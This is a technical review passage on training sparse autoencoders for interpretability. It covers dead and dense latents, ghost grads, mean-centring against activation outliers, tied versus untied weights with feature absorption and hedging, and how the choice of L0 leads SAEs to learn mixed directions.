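Retraining with the suspect direction blocked was also informative in a later case, which had the opposite result. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were artefacts. They trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, and removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations. New SAEs trained on what remained had far fewer such latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The number of frequently active latents also stabilised within about the first 100,000 training steps.

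Sun and colleagues concluded that the frequent latents reflect something in the network and identified roles for some, such as tracking the position in a sentence, but they explained fewer than half. The contrast with Nanda's result is also inexact because Nanda blocked a single direction, while Sun and colleagues removed a whole subspace. If Anthropic's explanation is right, removing all the weakly active neurons might have eliminated Nanda's shared direction too. So this test can show that latents depend on something in the activations, but not, by itself, that they represent a feature.

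Disagreement between seeds can also mislead. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that even when individual latents don't reappear, they can still lie in a subspace that is reproducible across seeds.

### Ghost grads: a fix that worked better with a bug

Understanding the cluster did not stop latents from dying. If a latent never activates, ReLU gives it no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. In *Circuits Updates – January 2024*, Anthropic introduced an additional loss, "ghost grads", to replace periodic resets.

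The method runs the SAE a second time using only the latents inactive for 2 million tokens. It replaces ReLU with an exponential function, which is always positive and always has a gradient. It then scales the combined output of these latents to half the length of the SAE's current reconstruction error and measures its distance from that error. It scales this new loss to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total. The gradient makes dead latents more likely to activate and turns their decoder directions towards the parts of the input that the live latents don't reconstruct.

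Anthropic reported that ghost grads, an extra loss for dead latents, left very few latents dead, often none, and performed at least as well as resetting for the same number of live latents. A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead for an initial period of training, so the extra loss had applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic also said that ghost grads had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones, and that it did not understand well when or why they worked.

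In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan tested the method on models ranging from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters. The original version typically gave a worse trade-off between L0 and loss recovered than resetting did. Rajamanoharan identified the scaling as a likely cause. The method fixes the total size of the extra loss, so the push on each dead latent grows as the number of dead latents falls. A single dead latent would get roughly 1,000 times the push that each of 1,000 dead latents would get.

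Multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of dead latents corrects this. In the example, the multiplier is 0.0001 with one dead latent and 0.1 with 1,000, which cancels the difference. With this change, ghost grads did about as well as resetting, and treating all latents as dead at the start no longer helped. Rajamanoharan conjectured that the bug had helped by spreading an excessive push over every latent.

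Anthropic had judged the bug by its effect on training loss, which is a poor guide to the quality of latents. The same February notes describe a different sparsity penalty that improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but made the latents much harder to interpret.

By March 2024, Anthropic had fixed other bugs and changed more of its training process, and ghost grads no longer gave a meaningful improvement. The April recipe used neither ghost grads nor resets. The January result may have been correct for the setup at the time, but it did not hold for the improved one.

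*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* keeps the basic idea in a simpler form. It has a selection of dead latents, typically 512, model the reconstruction error, and adds the resulting loss to the training loss with a small fixed weight, typically 1/32. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls this the community's usual recipe. In its experiments without the extra loss, using 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, a standard encoder left 54–69% of latents dead, depending on the layer, while an encoder that scored inputs by cosine similarity left at most 0.1% dead.

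## Dead latents: almost none in GPT-2, 72% in AlphaFold3

The share of dead latents also depends on the network. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares SAEs trained with the same design and settings on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, compared with 72% on AlphaFold3. The share can vary nearly as much between layers of one network. In ESM3, a protein language model, it ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

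Simon and colleagues found that most of the latents in the AlphaFold3 SAE were dead before training began, because of a property of the activations that anyone can measure in advance. A researcher who saw only the number of dead latents might instead conclude that the network has few features and the dictionary is too big for it, or that the SAE needed a somewhat longer run.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

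A latent's pre-activation is the number the encoder computes for it before applying ReLU or TopK. ReLU sets a latent to zero wherever this number is negative. TopK also sets a latent with a positive pre-activation to zero wherever k other latents have larger pre-activations.

A latent that is inactive on every input gets no gradient, because small changes to its weights don't affect the reconstruction. It can become active only if the other latents or the SAE's shared bias change first.

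Dead latents reduce the dictionary's effective size. With 70% of 32,000 latents dead, only 9,600 remain to reconstruct the same activations. Some of them may have to represent several features each, which would bring back the superposition that the SAE was supposed to undo.

### How a large average activation kills latents

In layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions of the activation vector have a large, nearly constant value on every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that dimension adds 10 to a latent's pre-activation every time, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. The latent with the positive weight will be active on essentially every input and the one with the negative weight on none, whatever the other dimensions contain.

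More generally, for a latent with encoder direction w, an activation vector x and an average activation vector μ,

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The term w · μ is a constant shift, and w · (x − μ) is the signal, which varies from input to input. Simon and colleagues measure how far the shift dominates by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension and the bars denote a vector's length.

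This ratio is enough to predict how many latents start out dead. Encoder directions are random before training, so the shift varies across latents. It roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a typical latent, the signal's standard deviation across inputs is ‖σ‖/√d.

Under ReLU, a latent is dead if its shift is so negative that even the largest signal can't bring the total above zero. Among N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Simon and colleagues checked each latent on 100,000 inputs, which gives C = 4.26. The latent is therefore dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts turns this threshold into −C/γ, so

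share dead under ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the formula applies to networks of any width.

TopK sets a higher bar than zero. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much that nearly the same k latents have the largest pre-activations on every input. To be active at all, another latent has to reach the level that only k of the n shifts exceed. That level is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above the mean, which gives

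share dead under TopK ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The TopK shares below include the latents that ReLU alone would silence.

| γ | −C/γ | Dead under ReLU | t_k − C/γ | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.85 | 20% | 1.57 | 94% |
| 15 | −0.28 | 39% | 2.14 | 98% |
| No limit | 0 | 50% | 2.42 | 99.2% |

AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98–99% of its latents were dead before training, as the formula predicts. An SAE with 8,192 latents would start with only about 130 live ones. GPT-2's middle layers have a γ below 1, where the ReLU formula gives almost no deaths. (The TopK approximation becomes accurate only above a γ of about 3.)

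### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of latents dead at the start in 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match exactly, was 0.82 for deaths under ReLU and 0.89 for deaths under TopK. They didn't fit the formulas to these data. In synthetic data, deaths rose steadily with γ, and it made no difference whether they changed γ through the mean or the spread.

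This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though it rests on fewer than 454 independent tests because layers of the same network resemble each other. ESM3 alone supplied 47 layers, while AlphaFold3 supplied one. The result also depends on rescaling every activation vector to the same size before computing γ. Without that step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a large vision model, was −0.61, so γ calculated from raw activations could be misleading. The rescaling is reasonable because multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change which latents have the largest pre-activations at the start.

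The ReLU formula also overpredicts dead latents by 5 to 15 percentage points in some layers of ESM3 and a related protein model. The formula assumes that signals are normally distributed, so the largest of 100,000 should be about 4.3 standard deviations. In one ESM3 layer the largest was typically 8, enough to activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

It is an open question why some networks have a large γ, but the way they are trained may be part of the reason. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (2026) describes 64 small vision models trained on traffic signs with different settings. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, had the largest influence on how SAEs behaved. When weight decay was below about 0.01, the SAEs used the same small set of latents over and over. A large mean has a similar effect, but the cause here could be different.

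### Why longer training helps so slowly

Training can in principle remove the problem by moving the pre-encoder bias to the mean. Simon and colleagues used synthetic data to see how long this takes. At γ = 20, the latents that were positive but outside the top k revived within about 200,000 steps. By then the live latents had learned to reproduce the mean and their activations had started to fall, so the other latents needed smaller activations to enter the top k.

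Latents whose pre-activations were always negative recovered far more slowly because they depended on the bias moving toward the mean. When the researchers froze the bias, these latents never recovered. At γ ≤ 5, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% at γ = 20 but only 50–70% at γ ≥ 30, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

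The bias is slow to fit the mean because the encoder weights adjust first. When a weight multiplies a large input, a small change in it has a larger effect than the same change in the bias. Once the live latents reproduce the mean, little error remains to move the bias further.

Recovery can be worse in real networks because it also depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean is about 160 times as large as ESM3's. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3. These runs apparently didn't use the auxiliary loss that was used for the 72% figure.

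Several convergence checks would miss this. The dead count can level off for hundreds of thousands of steps and look settled. A second seed should give almost the same count, because the formula doesn't depend on the seed. The total can also stay flat while the causes change a lot. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents shut out by TopK fell by 79 percentage points early in training, while the share with permanently negative pre-activations rose by 76. Counting dead latents separately for each cause before the first training step would have revealed the problem with almost no compute. Comparing the bias with the mean would also have revealed it. On three real networks, including AlphaFold3, the bias had moved less than 0.3% of the way to the mean after 100,000 steps.

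### What centring fixed

If the mean causes the deaths, subtracting it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues subtracted it by starting the bias at the centre of the activations instead of zero, which is called mean-centring. The share of AlphaFold3 latents dead at the start fell from 98% to under 5%. On a middle layer of ESM3, an uncentred SAE ended training with about 75% of its latents dead, while a centred one stayed near zero throughout.

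The centred dictionaries also seem better. In ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents had latents that detected 100 of 187 known biological concepts with an F1 above 0.7, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents had them for only 73. On synthetic data with γ = 40, the MMCS between true features and learned directions was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. MMCS is a loose measure, but this difference is too large to dismiss.

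Bricken and colleagues had already used centring, starting their bias at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* follows them. Simon and colleagues add an account of when centring matters and a warning about which centre to use. In four vision and language models, a few extreme activation vectors pull the ordinary average away from a typical vector. In one layer of DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 92% with the ordinary average and none with the geometric median.

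Even after centring, Evo1, a model of DNA, still had 73% of its latents dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Just 4 of its 4,096 principal components (the independent directions in which activations vary) carry 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those directions therefore have the largest pre-activations on nearly every input. Whitening, which rescales the components to equal variance, left no latents dead at the start of training. But it also gives tiny variations as much weight as large ones in the SAE's reconstruction, which may not be what a researcher wants.

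### Which remedy treats which cause

Latents that are initially active can also die during training. Bricken and colleagues found that more latents died with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training runs. In a centred SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Simon and colleagues raised the L1 penalty enough to kill about 80% of latents, none of which had been dead at the start.

AuxK, the auxiliary loss from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gives a gradient to the dead latents with the largest pre-activations by having them model the reconstruction error. It increases training compute by about 10%. Simon and colleagues point out that ReLU comes before this calculation, so latents with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. AuxK also doesn't make the bias learn faster. In their tests, it mainly helped by keeping live latents from falling below zero while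 dead ones were reviving.

| Remedy | What it does | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Resets dead latents to match badly reconstructed inputs | Deaths during training | Leaves the original cause in place |
| AuxK | Trains dead latents on the reconstruction error | Missing the top k; deaths during training | Cannot reach latents with negative pre-activations |
| Matched starting weights | Starts each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction | Probably latents that make the reconstruction worse early on | Leaves the mean in place |
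| Mean-centring | Starts the bias at the centre of the activations | A large mean | Does not help with low-rank activations or a harsh penalty |

Resampling may even be counterproductive when the mean is large. A latent reset to match an uncentred input would point mostly along the mean, so it might activate on almost every input. This is an inference from the geometry rather than an experimental result.

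Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced matched starting weights in 2024, OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Unlike tied weights, they allow a latent's encoder and decoder directions to separate as soon as training begins. They probably help because latents avoid the useless decoder directions that Anthropic blamed for the near-dead cluster.

The results with AuxK are mixed. On the middle layer of ESM3, it reduced the dead share from about 75% to 25%, and on synthetic data with γ = 40 it eventually matched centring, after about 800,000 steps. In another synthetic test with the same γ and a larger dictionary, more than 84% of latents were dead at all but the highest learning rate. Ghost grads, the related method from the previous section, didn't fix deaths caused by the mean either.

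SAEs trained on GPT-2 can also have many dead latents when the dictionary is very large. The SAE with almost none had 8,192 latents, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports up to 90% dead on GPT-2 with 2 million latents and no remedies. GPT-2's mean is unlikely to be the cause, since the usual recipe in that work already starts the bias at the geometric median. AuxK and matched starting weights together accounted for most of the improvement, so a researcher with a very large dictionary may need these remedies as well as centring.

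Anthropic's January 2025 recipe sets each latent's encoder offset so that, before training, every latent is active on the same share of inputs and about 10,000 latents are active on each input. This compensates for the mean without subtracting it. The recipe also puts a small penalty on inactive latents, which gives them a gradient. Anthropic found the penalty extremely helpful against dead latents but did not test every part of the recipe separately.

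### Dead latents in published dictionaries

The rate of dead latents differed considerably between two large projects from 2024, even though both came from leading laboratories. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and OpenAI trained one on GPT-4.

| Network | Latents | Dead | Live, approximately | Definition of dead |
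|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens after training |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Same |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Same |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million | Inactive for 10 million tokens |

The GPT-4 dictionary had more live latents than a dictionary twice its size. The Claude dictionaries used Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, so that recipe's dead rate of under 1% did not hold as the dictionaries grew. A low dead rate in a small trial run is therefore weak evidence that a large run will have a low dead rate too.

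The number of inputs in the definition matters too. A latent that is active on one token in a million has a 90% chance of never activating in a sample of 100,000 tokens and being counted as dead, but in a sample of 10 million the chance is about 1 in 20,000. Simon and colleagues found that their counts levelled off by 100,000 inputs, so their choice suits dictionaries of 8,192 latents, but it wouldn't suit the largest Claude dictionary. That SAE had fewer than 300 latents active per token, spread over 12 million live ones, so an average live latent was active at most once in about 39,000 tokens, and many must have been much rarer.

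### What a low dead count leaves out

A latent counts as live if it is active even once, or if it is active on every input because it points along the mean. The share of dead latents can therefore easily fall without the dictionary improving. When Simon and colleagues normalised the size of each ESM3 activation vector instead of centring, the dead share fell from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE found fewer biological concepts. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents were active on each input, ten times the target.

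A low count of dead latents also doesn't show that training has finished. Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary were dead, but OpenAI did not have enough computing power to train the dictionary to convergence. Huben's first Othello SAE had almost no dead latents, yet it missed most of the known features.

A high count is a better reason to worry, though the live latents may still be worth studying. In the Claude dictionary with 65% dead latents, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge.

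Average interpretability scores can hide dead latents. Automatic scoring software needs examples of text that activates each latent. A dead latent has none, so the software may drop it without reporting the omission. Suppose two SAEs each have 10,000 latents. One has 1,000 live latents with an average score of 0.8, and the other has 8,000 with an average of 0.7. Counting dead latents as zero reverses the ranking, with averages of 0.08 and 0.56. Simon and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting scores for all 8,192 latents in order. On ESM3, the curve for the uncentred SAE drops to zero at around the 1,500th latent, and the curve for the centred one at around the 5,000th.

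## Tied and untied weights in models with known features

A latent can be alive and still miss many of the inputs it seems to detect. This can happen when an SAE's encoder and decoder directions are free to differ, as they have been in most SAEs since Bricken and colleagues untied them in 2023. One argument for untying them is that the two directions differ in trained SAEs. But in toy models with known features, they can differ because the SAE has learned the wrong features.

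### The case for untying

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda argued that one direction can both detect and represent a feature well only if all the features are at right angles to each other, which superposition rules out.

Suppose feature A is the direction (1, 0) and feature B is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If a latent for A uses A's direction as its encoder, its activation is 0.6 on an input that contains only B. A negative offset could bring this to 0, but would also cut the latent's activation on A from 1 to 0.4. The encoder direction (1, −0.75) avoids the problem because it gives 1 for A and 0 for B. The decoder direction must still be (1, 0) to reconstruct A, so the best encoder and decoder have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

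Excluding the near-dead cluster, Nanda found a median similarity of only 0.5 between each latent's encoder and decoder, and took this as evidence against tying. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57. It also reports lower similarity in latents that closely resemble another latent, as Nanda's argument predicts.

### How absorption works

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that absorption, the failure in the earlier "animal" and "dog" example, makes the two directions differ even when there is no overlap to correct for. Absorption involves a parent feature f1, such as "starts with S", and a child feature f2, such as the word "short", which occurs only when f1 does. If the two features are at right angles and each has strength 1, the SAE receives either f1 alone or f1 + f2, and two different dictionaries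 reconstruct both inputs perfectly.

| Dictionary | Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Activation on f1 | Activation on f1 + f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Parent | f1 | f1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Child | f2 | f2 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | Parent | f1 − f2 | f1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed | Child | f2 | f1 + f2 | 0 | 1 |

As in the earlier example, the absorbed dictionary activates one fewer latent when both features are present. However, its parent latent, which looks like a detector for words starting with S, does not activate on "short". Reconstruction is perfect and neither latent is dead, so the checks in the earlier sections would not detect the problem.

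There is also a continuous path between the two dictionaries. Let the parent's encoder be f1 − δf2 and the child's decoder f2 + δf1, where δ runs from 0 (correct) to 1 (absorbed). On f1 + f2, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ and the child's is 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2

whatever the value of δ. The L1 penalty on that input is 2 − δ, which falls all the way along the path. If the decoder columns must have length 1, the child's activation becomes √(1 + δ²), but the total still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. The proof covers only dictionaries of this form and does not show that training will follow the path.

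Tied weights prevent absorption because each latent must read the same direction it writes. A parent latent that writes f1 therefore stays active on f1 + f2, and a child latent that writes f1 + f2 also activates on f1 alone. Because absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, Nanda's median of 0.5 could reflect absorption as well as useful corrections for overlap.

However, tying does not rule out every wrong dictionary. Two tied latents with directions (f1 − f2)/√2 and (f1 + f2)/√2 also reconstruct both inputs perfectly. Their L1 penalty is 1.41 on either input, while the correct dictionary's is 1 on f1 and 2 on f1 + f2. The wrong dictionary therefore has a lower average L1 penalty whenever the child is present in more than about 41% of the inputs that contain the parent.

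### What the toy experiments found

Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. They trained an untied SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only alongside the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed dictionary for that pair and recovered the other two features.

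Absorption was only partial when the data was less regular. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the parent latent's activation was typically about 1 when the parent was alone but only 0.22 when the child was also present. The parent latent has to stay slightly active because the child latent writes the two features in a fixed proportion and cannot adjust for changes in just one of them. Absorption was weaker when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent's activation was 0.67 when both were present. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. It improves reconstruction at a fixed L0 because using fewer latents on some inputs frees latents for others.

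*Broken Latents*, a follow-up post from the same research group, reports that a tied SAE recovered all four features in the original parent-and-child test. Tying also worked when ten features had to share nine dimensions, although reconstruction was no longer perfect.

The post then tested SAEs with more latents than features. With four independent features and eight latents, an untied SAE learned the four features, a duplicate of one and an unnecessary latent for a combination of two, leaving two latents dead. A tied SAE correctly learned one latent per feature and left the other four dead, so choosing the SAE with fewer dead latents would have meant choosing the worse dictionary. The tied SAE still recovered every feature after the researchers made two of them children of a third.

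### Too few latents breaks tied SAEs too

Tying the weights stops working when an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, which is probably true of any SAE trained on a language model. *Broken Latents* tested SAEs with five latents on 20 orthogonal features. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs recovered the five that contributed most to the squared error. *Broken Latents* then made one of the minor features a parent of two of those five. In the tied SAE, each child's latent now included part of the parent and a negative component of the other child. When the parent was itself one of the five, two latents shared three features.

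*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced this kind of mixing to the reconstruction loss. In its simplest case, an untied SAE has one latent for two features at right angles, a parent and a child. The parent is present in 25% of inputs, and the child in a fifth of those. A latent that represents only the parent misses the child in 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Adding some of the child to the latent's direction causes a small error when the parent is alone but greatly reduces the error when both are present. The best single direction contains about 0.24 of the child for each unit of the parent, and reduces the average error to about 0.038. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, in both its encoder and its decoder.

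They call this hedging. It gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, while absorption gets worse as it grows. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each small dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself. This discourages absorption, which leaves gaps in the general latents, but encourages hedging. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, ranks the Matryoshka design best on absorption, though TopK and BatchTopK reconstruct better at a given sparsity. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso got better results on several measures by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss.

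They also devised a test for hedging that doesn't require knowing the true features in advance. They add 64 latents to a trained SAE, train it further, and give an unextended copy the same extra training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that a new latent represents, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They therefore measure how much the old decoder directions differ between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, and subtract the same measurement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. The test takes a lot of compute because it requires two further training runs.

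### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They used the first letter of a word as the parent feature because anyone can check the right answer and linear probes can find it in the activations.

In one SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. The cosine similarity between latent 1085's decoder and the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

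To test whether the model used that contribution, they ablated latent 1085 by setting its activation to zero. This reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder before ablating the latent, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that latent 1085 had absorbed the first-letter information, at least for this word.

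They then measured how often absorption happens. For each letter, they took the latent or latents that best detected it and collected the words on which all of these were inactive but the probe was correct. They counted a word as a case of absorption only if one other latent had by far the largest effect when ablated and its direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

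Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably understates the problem, because it ignores weakly active parent latents and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved information about the first letter to a later position in the text.

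*SAEBench* avoids the layer limit by measuring how much each latent contributes to the probe direction, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes. This takes less compute, but it does not directly show that the model uses the information. First letters are also a narrow subject, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the benchmark to families of concepts.

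None of this shows that tying would help on a language model. *Broken Latents* reports, without giving figures, that the tied JumpReLU SAEs it trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something like it. Hedging is one possible explanation.

### What tying might cost

The toy models may be too simple to show the benefit of untied weights. In most of them the features are at right angles, so the best direction for detecting a feature is the feature's own direction, and untying the weights doesn't help. Even in the test with ten features in nine dimensions, the similarity between any two features was only about 0.1. Real features may overlap much more. A tied SAE can reduce interference between latents only by pushing their directions towards right angles, which would distort features that are similar.

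*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a harder test bed, with many known features and an adjustable amount of superposition. Comparing tied and untied SAEs on it at several levels of superposition would be more informative than studying more four-feature models.

Tying can also make an SAE less sparse or its reconstructions less accurate, but neither change necessarily means that its latents are worse. Absorption increases sparsity, so if tying prevents absorption, sparsity should get worse even as the latents get better. Reconstruction can also be misleading, since *SynthSAEBench* found that one SAE design, the MP-SAE, could exploit the overlap between features to reconstruct better without recovering them better. Still, preventing absorption may not explain all of the losses from tying. Untying slightly increased the number of known features that Huben's Othello SAEs found, and a tied dictionary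 that reconstructs badly may be missing real features.

To prevent absorption, the weights have to stay tied throughout training. Matching them only at the start, as many recent SAEs do, is not enough. Matched weights correspond to δ = 0 in the example above, and the L1 penalty starts to fall as soon as δ rises. The penalty would therefore push even an SAE that started with exactly the correct dictionary towards the absorbed one.

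### Reading the angle between encoder and decoder

The examples in this section show why the similarity between the two directions is an unreliable test for absorption, even though absorption separates them.

| Dictionary | Encoder–decoder similarity | Are the latents correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Features A and B, each with its own latent | 0.80 | Yes |
| Parent and child, fully absorbed | 0.71 | No |
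| One latent hedging between parent and child | About 1 | No |

The low similarity in the second row could also occur without absorption. Suppose the network has two features, f1 and f1 + f2, which never occur together. Their cosine similarity is 0.71, and the encoders that separate them cleanly are exactly those of the absorbed dictionary. Because the weights are the same in both cases, comparing weights cannot distinguish the two cases. The finding in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* is ambiguous for the same reason, since a child latent that absorbs its parent also comes to resemble it.

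High similarity between encoder and decoder doesn't rule out hedging either. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 0.94 among the latents it studied at layer 6 of Pythia-160M and concluded that hedging could not explain its results. But hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so it would produce a high value.

A high cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder does not rule out absorption in a real SAE, because the absorbed part can be small. For example, the decoder of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. If the encoder were identical to the decoder except for lacking that component, their similarity would still be 0.99.

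Typical values also vary a lot between SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports a mean of about 0.8 for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for Llama 3.1 8B. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports median angles of 24° to 50° across several SAE families, equivalent to similarities of 0.91 to 0.64.

Zhang and Wang attribute the gap mainly to sparsity. Activations cluster around their mean, so an encoder has to be nearly perpendicular to the mean or its latent will be active on almost every input. Sparsity probably explains little of the gap, because they found that decoders were also within a few degrees of perpendicular to the mean.

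The similarity is more useful for choosing which latents to examine. A low value means a latent's activations depend heavily on what the other latents detect, so its strongest examples may be misleading about what it represents. A researcher can look for inputs that point strongly along the latent's decoder direction but do not activate it. For latent 6510, these inputs should include "short". An ablation can then show whether another latent is supplying the missing feature.

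## Setting the number of active latents wrongly

Tying the weights does not stop an SAE from learning wrong directions if too few latents can be active at once. Researchers have usually treated L0, the number of active latents, as a free choice. They train SAEs at several values, plot reconstruction against L0, and favour designs that reconstruct better at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present, and that SAEs set to other values learn wrong directions.

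### Why a low L0 favours mixed latents

Suppose features A and B are at right angles, each has strength 1 when present, and they tend to occur together. Out of ten inputs, two contain only A, two contain only B, four contain both and two contain neither. The average number of features per input, the "true L0", is 1.2. A tied SAE has two latents but can use only one on each input.

In the correct dictionary, the latents point along A and B. In the mixed dictionary, the first latent still points along A, but the second points along 0.6A + 0.8B.

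| Input | Frequency | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2 in 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 2 in 10 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A and B | 4 in 10 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 2 in 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.088 |

The mixed latent reconstructs B less well, but it can nearly reconstruct A and B together by itself. The dictionary containing it has less than a quarter of the correct dictionary's error, so training will favour the dictionary with the mixed latent.

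Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for tied TopK SAEs without offsets. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the average error, so training would move away from it even if it started there.

They saw this happen in a BatchTopK SAE. Their data had five features at right angles to each other, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The presence of the first feature was correlated at 0.4 with the presence of each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. When they made the correlations negative, that component became negative. When they removed the correlations, the latents didn't mix features.

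The proof does not fully explain these results, because it implies positive mixing whenever two features occur together, even if they do so less often than they would by chance. The mismatch probably arises because the proof omits the decoder's constant vector. That vector can supply the average amount of every feature, so a latent reduces the error only by adding features that are more common than usual when it is active, or by subtracting features that are less common than usual.

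Negative mixing could be a serious problem in language models, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". More training would not remove the mixing, since the mixing lowers the error. SAEs trained with different seeds could also learn the same mixed directions.

### When L0 is too high

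If the SAE can now use both latents on the same input, and they point along 0.8A − 0.6B and B, it can reconstruct A as 1.25 times the first latent plus 0.75 times the second. This wrong dictionary reconstructs all ten inputs perfectly, with an average of 1.4 active latents. The correct dictionary also reconstructs them perfectly but needs only 1.2. If the SAE can use only 1.2 latents on average, only the correct dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly. At 1.4 or more, both do, and BatchTopK has no penalty favouring the sparser one. The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* includes a comment comparing this to giving an SAE too many latents, since spare capacity leads to degenerate solutions in both cases.

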